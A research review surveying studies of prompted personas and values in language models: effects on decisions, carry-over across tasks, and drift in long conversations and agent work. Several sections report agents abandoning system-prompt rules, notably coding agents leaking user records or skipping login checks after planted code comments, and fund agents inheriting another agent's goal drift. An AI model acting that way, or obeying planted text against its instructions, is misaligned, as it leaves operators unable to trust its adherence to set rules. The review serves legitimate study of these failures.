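The rules' effect persisted when the team reworded them and when they used a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, for the chair and deputy. On a subset of ten cases, changing the model moved the results by 3 to 20 points, less than the difference between the autocratic and avoidant personas. Because the deputy's prompt changed along with the chair's, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the chair alone.

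The personas also made repeated runs look more reliable. All three runs led to the same decision in 50% of cases without a persona, and in between 85% and 90% of cases with the autocratic or avoidant rules. But the personas pushed almost every decision in one direction, which made agreement likely by chance. A chair who operates at once in 93% of runs, whatever the case, will do so three times in a row about 80% of the time (0.93³). After correcting for chance, Bai and colleagues found no improvement in agreement.

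### When does a prompt affect the action?

The chairs with only traits in their prompts changed their decisions, while the personas in *The Personality Illusion* had almost no effect on behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which played the chairs, is much newer than the models Han and colleagues tested, and it reasoned at length before answering, whereas they asked for a single number or word. The chairs' prompts also used several sentences to describe what a person fears and wants, which gives a model more information than the personas' lists of trait words.

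The tasks may matter more than either. Medical guidelines accept both surgery and rehabilitation for mild cases of the spinal condition, so a chair could follow its persona without doing anything clearly wrong. But the card game came with its own goal, which left no choice for the persona to influence. The web agents fit this explanation too, because their personas had less influence when the page offered another reason to choose.

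The economic games look like an exception. Phelps and Russell told GPT-3.5 that the aim was to earn money, yet it gave much of the money away when playing an altruist. But they also instructed it to stay consistent with its role, which may be why it put the role ahead of earning money. An easy way to test this would be to add the same instruction to the card game prompt, or to remove the one about maximising points.

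Developers are safest writing down what a value requires in the situations the system will face and stating that it takes priority over the task's other goals. Rules had a stronger effect than traits on the chairs' decisions to operate, and traits, unlike rules, left the model to infer what the character would do. But rules cover only the situations the developer anticipated, and in any others the model has to apply the value without them.

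## Do prompted values carry over from one task to another?

A developer usually writes a system prompt once and then relies on it for whatever users ask. An assistant told to put honesty first should be honest in a sales chat, a product review and an expense report. To test this, researchers keep the prompt fixed and change the task.

It isn't obvious what counts as a value carrying over from one task to another, because one value can lead to very different behaviour. A kind person may speak softly to a grieving friend and shout at a child running into traffic. Some researchers have looked for the same pattern of actions in every task, and others for the right choice in each one, so their results differ.

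### One game with three stories

In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three text games with the same rules but different stories. The player is a student tracing a disease outbreak on an island, a support engineer diagnosing an IT fault, or a detective investigating a diamond theft in a mansion. Each game has four stages, six locations and four kinds of action: reading a document, talking to a character, running a test and moving to another location. The player can use each source only once per stage. Between stages, the program clears the context and carries forward only the model's last answer.

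The team wrote ten personas of about 80 words each and used them in all three games. One persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", and another reads slowly but persists. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B each played seven scenarios per game, three times with each persona, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

The story had a large effect on what the models did. The table shows how GPT-4o divided its actions, averaged over all personas. The remaining actions were moves between locations.

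| | Disease outbreak | IT fault | Diamond theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 24% | 58% | 39% |
| Talking | 29% | 6% | 18% |
| Testing | 6% | 7% | 19% |

The other two models showed the same pattern. For these three actions, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance as the persona. The only exception across all four actions was Llama's rate of moving, where the persona explained 25% of the variance and the story 21%.

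Wang and colleagues trace these habits to pre-training text, in which doctors consult people, engineers read documentation and detectives examine evidence. The names of the actions didn't cause the habits, since GPT-4o's rate of talking in the disease game rose from 31% to 52% when the team replaced the names with codes such as "ACTION_ALPHA".

The models may have favoured an action simply because it gave the best clues. That could explain the IT game, where sessions with more reading were more successful for all three models. It explains the other two games less well. Across their six combinations of game and model, taking the favoured action more often went with less success in three, more success in one, and no clear difference in two.

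A share of variance depends on what was tested, so the ratio of 5 to 31 holds only for these personas and stories. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the task the same and used personas with a trait at low, moderate or high intensity. The persona accounted for 92% of the variance in the models' self-reports. Personas also mattered within each of Wang and colleagues' games. When Llama played the disease game, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona.

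### Recognising a persona in another game

If personas carry over, a classifier trained to recognise them in one game should also recognise them in another. The team trained classifiers on 16 measures of behaviour, such as the share of actions spent reading and how often the player returned to a location. The classifiers named the right persona 31.9% of the time when trained and tested on the same game, against 10% by chance, but only 10.4% of the time when tested on a different game.

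The classifiers may explain this apparently complete failure to carry over. A classifier trained on the IT game labelled 97% of the disease-game sessions as the sociable persona. Talking is rare in the IT game, so nearly everyone in the disease game looks sociable by comparison. With ten equally common personas, a classifier that always gives the same answer will be right 10% of the time, however consistent the personas are.

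The study's behavioural consistency index avoids this problem by comparing each persona with the others in the same game. For each of the 16 measures,

z = (persona's average − average in that game) / standard deviation in that game

Suppose players in the disease game spend an average of 30% of their actions talking, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the sociable persona spends 40%. Its z-score is 1. In the IT game, the average is 6%, the standard deviation is 2 points, and the sociable persona spends 8%, so its z-score is again 1. The persona talks far less in the IT game, but in both games it is one standard deviation above the average.

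Each persona has 16 such scores per game. The index is the correlation between a persona's scores in two games, averaged over the three pairs of games. It is 1 if the persona stands out in the same ways in every game, and about 0 if its behaviour in one game doesn't predict its behaviour in another.

On this measure, how well values carried over depended heavily on the model. When the team shuffled the persona labels at random, only 5% of the resulting scores were above 0.33. At least five of Llama's ten personas scored above 0.33, compared with one of GPT-OSS's and none of GPT-4o's. The sociable persona had the highest average (0.44), but its score ranged from 0.80 for Llama to 0.22 for GPT-4o.

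### Does the prompt have to name the action?

Wang and colleagues argue that a persona carries over when its description mentions something the player can do, a link they call a behavioural anchor. For example, "conversation" corresponds directly to the action of talking, while "high-level thinking" matches none of the available actions.

Their statistical evidence for this is nearly circular. They count an anchor wherever a persona departs from the average in the same direction in all three games, then show that personas with more anchors have a higher index. But the index itself measures whether those departures agree.

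A rewriting experiment is better evidence. When the team replaced "conversation" and "discussion" in the sociable persona with phrases such as "dialogic sense-making", GPT-4o's index for the persona fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

That percentage overstates the result. The starting score of 0.22 was within the range that shuffled labels often produce, and most of the drop came from one pair of games, the IT fault and the theft. The rewritten persona still talked slightly more than average in all three games. The new wording was also jargon, so the experiment changed how clear the description was as well as how concrete. A plain description that names no action, such as "enjoys other people's company", would help separate the two effects.

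The team repeated the experiment with a persona who wants to "examine each available resource once". Removing the concrete words lowered its index by 57%, from 0.86 to 0.37. But the same persona scored about zero on GPT-4o in the study's main results, so this second drop is hard to interpret.

The number of action words in a persona's description also didn't significantly predict whether the persona would carry over. The description of the quick, intuitive persona contains none, yet that persona had the second-highest index.

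Even a direct order didn't remove the story's influence. The team told GPT-4o to spend at least 60% of its actions on reading, talking or testing. This raised the rate of the requested action in eight of nine cases; the exception was the order to run tests in the theft game, which had no effect. The rate still varied by 17 to 27 percentage points from one game to another. Since players could use each source only once per stage, reaching 60% may sometimes have been impossible.

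### From learning styles to values

All ten personas described learning styles, not moral values, but the lesson about wording may well extend to values. "Values honesty" doesn't name an item on a menu, so a model has to work out what honesty requires in each new task. This fits the simulated hospital meetings in the previous section, where rules of conduct affected the chairs' decisions more than descriptions of their traits did.

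The index is a poor test of values, because no value requires a fixed rate of reading or talking. An investigator who cares about other people might interview every patient in the outbreak but go straight to the server logs in the IT game, because a quick repair helps the users most. That investigator would score as inconsistent on the index.

A value can also rule out actions, which a learning style rarely does. An honest detective can't invent a witness without acting out of character, whereas a sociable one can still read a letter. The games offered no choice that a value would rule out, so they couldn't show whether a prompted value would prevent the same wrong act in all three stories.

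There is a little direct evidence that a model can apply a person's values to a new topic. In *HugAgent* (2025), GPT-4o predicted people's opinions on topics such as healthcare, surveillance and zoning after reading their views on the same topic, their views on a different topic, or nothing. Views on a different topic helped, but less than views on the same topic. This order held in all 20 runs, though they covered only four people.

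### From surveys to conversations

Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, varied the kind of text instead of the story. They gave five open models (Qwen2.5 32B, Ministral 8B and three Llama 3 models of 3 to 70 billion parameters) personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or politics. Each model answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, replied to open questions, and held short conversations with another model. GPT-4o judged which traits the writer showed in everything except the survey answers.

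The team measured consistency with entropy:

entropy = −Σ p · log(p) / log(n)

Here n is the number of possible labels, such as "left" and "right", and p is the share of responses with each label. Entropy is 0 when every response gets the same label and 1 when the labels are evenly split. With two labels, a nine-to-one split gives 0.47. For Llama 3.3 70B, average entropy was 0.07 for happiness, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics, so its political personas were the least consistent.

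The models were most consistent in surveys, essays and social media posts, which call for an opinion. They were less consistent in replies to open questions. In those replies and in the conversations, traits assigned in the prompt were not significantly more consistent than unassigned traits.

This doesn't mean that the personas' values changed from one task to another. Reusens and colleagues split every neutral response evenly between the labels, so a persona that shows no sign of a trait counts as inconsistent. A libertarian persona answering a question about music has no reason to mention the state. The team read the answers and found that such neutral responses were often why the political scores were poor.

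The trained default also narrows the difference between assigned and unassigned traits. Unless told otherwise, the models sounded cheerful, agreeable and conscientious, so those traits looked consistent even when nobody had assigned them. Personas that went against this default were often harder to maintain. The models had trouble being consistently antagonistic or careless, though they managed to be sad.

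### Values and everyday preferences

A better test would use tasks in which the persona's trait determines the right choice. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 2,460 such tasks for *AgentPersonaBench* and ran them on 20 recent models. Each model received a profile with hundreds of details about an invented person. At least one detail mattered for the task, but the task itself never mentioned it.

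For a vegan persona, the test was choosing a meal, which could take four forms:

- In the survey, the model picked dishes from a list.
- In the chat, it asked an assistant for dinner ideas, and the assistant kept suggesting meat or fish.
- On the web, it ordered from a mock restaurant site.
- In the app, it placed an order by operating a desktop program through its screen.

The model passed if it avoided animal products throughout. Across the benchmark, code checked about four fifths of the results and a language model judged the rest. Overall pass rates ranged from 50.5% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 84.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 82.1%.

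The next table gives the median pass rate for six kinds of trait. The benchmark classes the first three as values. The medians cover 19 models, except those for the app, which cover 16.

| Trait | Survey | Chat | Web | App |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 86% | 88% | 86% | 74% |
| Attitude to risk | 75% | 90% | 88% | 82% |
| Worldview | 82% | 59% | 84% | 73% |
| Food | 81% | 49% | 68% | 73% |
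| Media | 85% | 49% | 64% | 69% |
| Sport | 67% | 34% | 53% | 48% |

Motivation and attitude to risk held up well outside the survey, except that motivation dropped in the app. In chat, preferences about food, media and sport fell by more than 30 points and worldview fell by 23, so the advantage of values over everyday preferences varies. Some of these figures are based on few tasks. The published percentages imply that the survey had only about 17 on worldview and eight on risk.

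In chat, the other speaker was also trying to talk the persona out of its preference, so the change of format doesn't fully explain the fall. Models may give way more easily on taste than on principle.

Another possibility is that the values in the profiles were often close to the models' trained defaults. The benchmark's checks make it hard to pass by guessing, but a model that already favours kindness could pass a task about a kind persona without using the profile. Each trait in the benchmark has a contrasting one that calls for the opposite choice, so running the same tasks with both would show how much of the result came from the prompt.

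### How often does the same persona pass everywhere?

The category figures compare different tasks, so Huang and colleagues also tested six OpenAI models on 140 scenarios that existed in all four forms. GPT-6 Astra passed between 80% and 89% of the scenarios in each form, but it passed all four forms of only 64% of them. GPT-5.6 Luna passed all four forms of 38%.

Some decline to a compound figure like 64% is inevitable, because Astra had to pass each scenario in all four forms. If its failures in each form had been independent, it would have passed about 52% of the scenarios in all four (0.85 × 0.857 × 0.893 × 0.80). If its failures had overlapped as much as possible, it would have passed 80%. The actual result is between the two, so Astra's success in one form somewhat predicted its success in another.

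Astra's survey and chat results disagreed in 19% of the scenarios. When GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna repeated identical tasks, pairs of runs disagreed in 8% to 26% of cases, depending on the model and the format. Those are different models and a larger set of tasks, but the comparison suggests that random variation could have produced much of Astra's disagreement even without a change of format.

A survey is still an unreliable check on how a persona will act. In the app, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 31% of the scenarios it had passed in the survey, and Astra failed 14%. Some of these failures may have occurred because the models had trouble operating the app. But the result fits the gap between self-report and behaviour described in the previous section. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) also found this gap when it tested the two in separate sessions.

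### Why did the story win in one study and the persona in the other?

The two studies have no models in common. Huang and colleagues tested systems from 2026, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024. Newer models may simply be better at applying a persona to a new task.

The tasks probably matter too. A prompt doesn't always have to name the action, since most current models can connect a profile of a vegan to clicking on a chickpea curry. But being vegan rules out some of the options in the meal task, whereas every action in the investigation games was compatible with every persona. When the persona leaves the choice open, the model's usual behavior in that kind of situation has more influence on what it does.

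Models can still follow these habits when the persona's values imply a different choice. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a persona who distrusts social media sets up a new device. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both installed photo-sharing and public-feed apps, which are ordinary choices for a new phone. GPT-6 Sol chose an encrypted notes app and a weather app that asked for few permissions.

This suggests that a clear prohibition in a value prompt will carry over better than a general ideal. "Never mislead a customer" rules out certain replies in any task, while "care about customers" is compatible with almost anything an assistant might do. Neither study tested this directly, but an experiment could give the same model both kinds of prompt for one value and count violations across several unrelated tasks.

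### Inconsistency without a value prompt

A model's values can also differ between tasks when the prompt doesn't ask for particular values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared short and long answers from small models in five families: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2 and OLMo. The models first chose between two actions in the dilemmas from DailyDilemmas. They then wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with the considerations they favoured most.

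The values behind the short choices correlated only weakly with those that came first in the long answers. Among the long answers, preferences inferred from ten and twenty arguments matched each other more closely than either matched those inferred from five. Post-training made the short and long answers somewhat more consistent, but the correlation remained weak.

Part of this mismatch may come from the scoring. In the long answers, a value's score depends on how early it appears, averaged over only the answers that mention it. A value that appears once, in first place, would therefore outrank one that appears second every time. The scoring for the short choices instead infers preferences from the groups of values behind each action. Even a perfectly consistent model might get different rankings from the two methods.

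A model's scores can differ between tasks even without a value prompt, and researchers need to account for that difference when they judge a prompt. Suppose a model with no value prompt scores 5 for honesty on a questionnaire and 3 in its essays. One prompt raises the scores to 6 and 4, and another raises only the questionnaire score, to 6. The model looks inconsistent under both prompts, but the first had the same effect in both tasks, while the second worked only on the questionnaire.

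To tell these cases apart, researchers need results with and without the prompt in every task. Reusens and colleagues made a related comparison between assigned and unassigned traits. The consistency index in the game study compares each persona only with the other personas, so it can't measure how far any persona moved the model from its trained default.

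## Do prompted values last through long conversations and agent work?

An assistant whose system prompt puts honesty first may answer hundreds of messages or edit dozens of files before its job is done. If it's acting on some other priority by the end, there are three likely reasons: it never adopted the value, the instruction's effect weakened as the conversation grew, or the assistant gave in to someone arguing for a different value. Researchers can't distinguish these reasons by testing only at the end, so they have to test from the beginning, both with and without such arguments.

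### Values that agents never adopted

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave about 1,200 agents the profiles of real World Values Survey respondents. Each profile included details such as age, job and religion, and the person's position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Survival values stress economic and physical security. The agents then talked in pairs about topics such as the retirement age. Each agent had about six conversations and carried a summary of the earlier ones into the next.

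Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged which values each agent expressed in its first two conversations. Under the strict rule, an agent with a traditional profile had to lean traditional. The lenient rule also allowed a balanced position. An agent counted as drifting if the values it expressed over its whole history differed from those in its first two conversations.

| Model | Expressed its profile, strict | Expressed its profile, lenient | Drifted, strict | Drifted, lenient |
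|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

The low drift rates are weak evidence on whether prompted values fade. Roughly half or more of the agents failed at the start and very few changed afterwards, but an agent that starts with the wrong values and keeps them counts as stable. The whole history also includes the first two conversations, about a third of the average agent's total, which dilutes any later change. The conversations averaged fewer than ten turns and only summaries carried over, so no agent had to keep its values through a very long transcript.

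Agents assigned a balanced position on either scale were the most likely to fail. Many that should have been traditional on the first scale and balanced on the second came across as traditional and focused on survival. Similarly, the models in the CLASH study seldom gave an ambiguous verdict for a character who weighed two values equally.

Telling agents to argue in a persuasive style also multiplied the odds of failure by 5.0 for GPT-4o and by 3.3 for the other two models. Atif and colleagues suspect that the aim of winning an argument competes with the persona. The judge may also have misread some of these agents. The prompt told every agent to work out the other person's values before replying. A persuasive agent might then appeal to those values, and the judge could mistake them for the agent's own.

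When the team removed the demographic details and left only the values, the strict rate rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reached 39% for Gemma, a gain within the margin of error. This smaller experiment had 82 agents and a different mix of profiles, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the two large gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Demographic details may lead a model to infer values that conflict with the stated ones. For instance, a real 70-year-old farmer may have given very secular answers, while the training text associates old farmers with tradition.

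### Fading over a conversation

There is evidence that instructions faded even in early chatbots. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". At each round they asked one copy a test question and used a program to check whether it still followed its prompt. LLaMA 2 Chat 70B and GPT-3.5 both drifted significantly from their prompts within eight rounds. LLaMA also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that copy's replies.

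The team's proposed explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs all the earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, and the system prompt's share is

π(t) = Σ α(t, i)

where α(t, i) is the weight on token i when the model produces token t, and the sum covers the tokens of the system prompt. If attention were spread evenly, a prompt of 100 tokens would get 10% of it after 1,000 tokens and 2.5% after 4,000. In LLaMA 2 7B, the share instead stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

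This shows only that attention to the system prompt and obedience to it fell together. Li and colleagues also tested a method that increases attention to the system prompt, and it balanced stability and performance better than two alternatives. That result somewhat supports the explanation, but extra attention might strengthen an instruction even if something else had weakened it.

Prompted personas fade more slowly in later models, but they still fade. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the personas of fictional characters and ran conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models gradually fell out of character, and their scores on a personality test moved towards those they got with no persona. Every conversation fit in the model's context window, so the model could still read the persona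 prompt. Fidelity fell further when users asked for ordinary help, such as recipes, than when they interviewed the character. Unlike those requests, interview questions keep bringing the character back into the conversation.

### Do reminders help?

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeating a persona prompt helps keep its effect from fading. The study used 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, the same four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54, without seeing the persona prompt.

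Some reminders came at fixed points, and others came when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. Each one was a general two-sentence reminder, the complete persona prompt, or a new instruction from a monitoring model that listed the behaviours to correct. Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply.

| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
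|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| General | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| General | When drifting | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Complete persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Complete persona | When drifting | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | When drifting | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages cover only the period after the eighth turn, when reminders could have an effect. Even with specific corrections, the score fell by almost 8 points, mostly before the first reminder.

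Waiting for drift before sending a reminder brought no consistent benefit over a fixed schedule, and it didn't reduce the number of reminders. The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing. But the specific corrections had an advantage, because the monitoring model received the 18 items on the rating scale with the student's current score on each, so its corrections were in effect aimed at what the raters were checking. They might do less for other behaviour.

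The falling scores may also overstate the drift. The raters saw only the latest four turns, so they may have given a lower score to a student who had already described a distracted morning and moved on to other subjects. The study didn't test values, but its results suggest that a developer who wants a model to stay honest should correct particular lapses, such as leaving out a delivery delay, as well as repeating "be honest".

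### Drift in the assistant's own manner

The trained default can shift during a conversation too. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, measured this with 57 real coding sessions donated by developers. They copied a session at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect what followed. In a fresh chat, a model might answer that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might choose Python.

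In the main comparison, the team gave 23 models from ten organisations text from one long session. A judge rated from 0 to 3 how closely each answer kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant. The drift score is the average rating after meaningless filler of the same length minus the average rating after the real session. The drift score was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about zero. The team later extended the comparison to newer models, where Claude Opus 5 scored 1.20 and GPT-6 scored near zero.

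This is a change in the assistant's own manner, not in prompted values, because nobody had asked the models to adopt any. It also doesn't look like fading, since the shift appeared early and didn't grow steadily, and replacing the old conversation with a summary made almost no difference. Text from unrelated coding sessions had about the same effect as the real conversation, so the models seem to respond to the kind of text in their context. In the main comparison, every model read a transcript from a Claude session, so most of them were continuing another model's work.

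The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 drifted by an average of only 0.165 with the main judge, and other judges disagreed even on the direction. The subject of the conversation probably matters too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found little drift in coding and much more in talk about therapy or philosophy.

As with comparisons between tasks, a test of a value prompt over a long conversation therefore needs a matching run without the prompt.

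### Coding agents under pressure

The agents in the World Values Survey simulation argued with one another, but Atif and colleagues did not compare them with agents that faced no arguments. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents with and without pressure to abandon a prompted value. They ran GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 in OpenCode, a program that lets a language model read and edit a software project's files.

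Each agent received 12 requests in random order, each for a new function in a file. Its system prompt included a rule that favoured one value over another. In separate runs, the prompt included the opposite rule instead.

| Values | Rule for the first value | Rule for the second value |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and privacy | Send user records on in full | Anonymise every user record |
| Convenience and security | Write test-account passwords into the code | Never write those passwords into the code |
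| Efficiency and security | Rely on the login check already made | Check the login again before each sensitive operation |

The rules were long and emphatic, with examples for each part of the project. Only half of the experiments included code comments with arguments against the rule. Some of these comments read like a colleague's friendly tip, and others like an official notice. According to the sternest comment against sending full records, outside auditors had found a critical breach of privacy law, and anyone who continued would be reported to management. Each combination ran ten times, and a program checked the new code for violations.

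GPT-5 mini showed the clearest results. When the rule was to send full records, it never broke the rule without the comments but broke it almost every time with them. When the rule was to rely on the earlier login check, its violation rate under pressure rose from 0% at the start to 100% by the ninth request. When the rule favoured privacy or security, opposing comments had little effect.

When comments argued for privacy, Claude Haiku 4.5 also abandoned the rule to send full records, and when they argued for security, it increasingly left out the passwords. But it almost always followed the efficiency rule. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, was told to anonymise the records but sometimes sent them in full after reading comments about the needs of data analysts, and it told the user that it was doing so.

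Violations tended to increase over the 12 requests, mostly in the runs with comments. GPT-5 mini had no privacy violations in equally long runs without the comments, so pressure from the comments, rather than length alone, caused its privacy violations.

### Why the asymmetry points to trained values

A simple model shows what the two-way design adds. Suppose the system prompt holds the agent to its rule with strength s, the comments push against the rule with strength c, and training has left a leaning towards privacy of strength v. The agent breaks the rule to send full records if

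c + v > s

and breaks the rule to anonymise them if

c > s + v

With s = 5, c = 4 and v = 2, the agent breaks the first rule (6 > 5) and keeps the second (4 < 7). If v were zero, it would treat both rules alike. An agent that had forgotten its instructions, or believed whatever it read last, should also be about as easy to move in either direction. The difference must therefore come from something other than the prompt's demand, and the obvious candidate is a leaning left by training. The value prompt worked at first but didn't remove that leaning.

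This argument assumes that the comments were equally strong on both sides, which is doubtful. A warning about auditors and fines is more alarming than a complaint about lost accuracy, and an agent might reasonably have taken the notice for a newer company policy. But Grok read the same comments, and a second check, by a model looking for deliberate violations, found that Grok broke the privacy rule on purpose but not the rule to send full records. If stronger comments for privacy were the only cause of the asymmetry in the other two models, Grok should have shown it too.

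The results for passwords are weaker evidence. An agent that forgets a rule to include passwords will break it by leaving them out, whereas an agent that forgets a rule against them will probably still comply. GPT-5 mini and Grok left out more passwords over time even without comments, and the second check didn't show that this was deliberate. Privacy is a fairer test because the agent had to choose one of two settings every time. The efficiency result is even stronger evidence because GPT-5 mini had to write an extra check that its system prompt prohibited.

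Saebo and colleagues point out that this makes the agents easy to manipulate. Someone who can edit the code could invent a security warning and get an agent to ignore legitimate instructions. But all three pairs involve privacy or security, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would abandon a rule about readable code as easily.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

Agents don't always abandon a prompted goal when it conflicts with other concerns. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a fictional investment fund. The system prompt told the models to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to protect the environment instead. The simulation came from *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted little from its prompted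 goal in runs of more than 100,000 tokens.

The drift score is

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money serving the goal − money serving the rival goal) / total budget

A fund that has invested 70% of its budget for profit and 30% for the environment scores 0.3. GPT-4o mini drifted over the 30 steps. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations.

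The team then gave these newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten steps. Although the system prompt still asked for profit, Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini kept drifting. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reasoned before acting did better, but they often identified the right goal without fully returning to it. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. In a harder version, the prompt told the agent to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. When given a record of GPT-4o mini failing to switch, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift.

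Some of this drift may have come from agents neglecting their existing holdings, which doesn't necessarily mean their goals had changed. In the harder version, the models usually put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental ones they had inherited. Even GPT-5 mini had trouble when the system prompt lacked an explicit instruction to use the whole budget, including existing holdings.

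A different experiment is harder to explain that way. The team had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3 and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasoned first usually switched. For some models, a record of their past actions can evidently outweigh the current instruction.

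A general tendency to follow the system prompt doesn't explain which models resisted drift. When a user's message openly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3 followed the system prompt more often than any other model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift.

The team also built a hospital simulation in which agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while critically ill patients died in the queue. Most of the newer models, including GPT-5 mini, kept to this goal. When models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had given in to the pressure, only Qwen3 drifted noticeably. This is surprising if trained values always win in the end, since these models would presumably favour treating the sickest first by default. Perhaps the apparent source of the pressure matters. The notices in the coding experiment looked like company policy, while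 the deaths in the queue gave agents a moral reason to disobey but no apparent permission.

### When the persona drops out of the system prompt

A persona can also disappear because the software stops sending it. In February 2026, a personal assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as somebody else. It also told its user, in a message, that it couldn't message him. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, found that the program running the agent had included the persona in the system prompt when a session started but not when it resumed. The conversation history was intact, so the model could still read what it had said as Paul.

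Fraile Navarro first suspected that the failure was caused by automated messages that regularly prompted the agent to check for work. In tests with the persona in place, these messages never caused the failure, even when he replayed the original conversation. Without the persona, 37 of 40 sessions failed after between one and 15 such messages, compared with none of the 20 sessions in which the program sent the persona every time.

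The conversation history could sometimes keep the model in character after the persona was removed from the system prompt. The model stayed in character in all 20 sessions where the last exchange before the removal was with a person and mentioned Paul often. Putting the persona back in the prompt also restored the character at once.

Agents often conversed normally after losing the persona. When the user contradicted the agent, 13 of the 37 failed sessions returned to normal conversation. But when Fraile Navarro asked agents that had recovered in this way who he was talking to, only one of 18 answered as Paul, and the other 17 said they were Claude. With the persona in place, all 17 agents he asked answered as Paul. In another test, he left Paul's name out of the greeting, and all ten agents replied normally but said they were Claude when he asked.

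These agents had reverted to the model's usual identity, but the training may not have been the only cause, because the program's own system prompt remained and was written for an assistant called Claude. The study covered just one model and asked about identity, not values, so an agent that called itself Claude might still have shared Paul's priorities. A developer can prevent the failure by sending the persona with every turn, and can check for it by asking the agent who it is, since a chat can look normal even after the persona is lost.

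## How much of the trained default survives under a persona?

Even a persona that lasts for a whole conversation may not cause everything the model does. If a model playing a kind character helps a stranger, but would have helped without the persona, the persona made no difference to that choice. Tests of whether a model stays in character cannot detect this, because they measure only how well its behaviour fits the persona.

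### Five models, five personas

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) gave the same five personas to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3 to see whether the results depended more on the persona or on the model. Four of the personas were short system prompts for a utilitarian, a Taoist, an empathetic and a corporate assistant, and the fifth was an empty prompt.

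The 25 combinations of model and persona answered questions from AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions such as "What's the purpose of life?", and judged one another's answers. A judge saw two anonymous answers, commented on each, and picked the one that better met eight criteria for "universal kindness" or declared a tie. The models didn't see these criteria when they wrote their answers. Judges compared each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties.

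A statistical model then estimated T_ij, roughly the chance that judge i would pick j's answer as the best of all 25. The final scores satisfy

t_j = Σ_i t_i · T_ij

so a judge's opinion counts in proportion to its own score. Suppose there are only two models. A gives 70% of its trust to itself and 30% to B, while B gives 60% to A and 40% to itself. A plain average would give A a score of 0.65. The formula gives it 0.67, because A scores higher than B and its opinion therefore carries more weight.

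The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the 25 scores and the model for 21%. Chang and colleagues conclude that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

These shares of variance depend on what the team compared. All four written personas were pleasant, and the utilitarian and Taoist prompts both contained the word "kind", so a cruel persona would probably have raised the persona's share. The persona's 79% also includes any interaction between model and persona, such as one model responding more strongly than another to the same prompt. The model's 21% therefore covers only the part of its influence that is the same under every persona.

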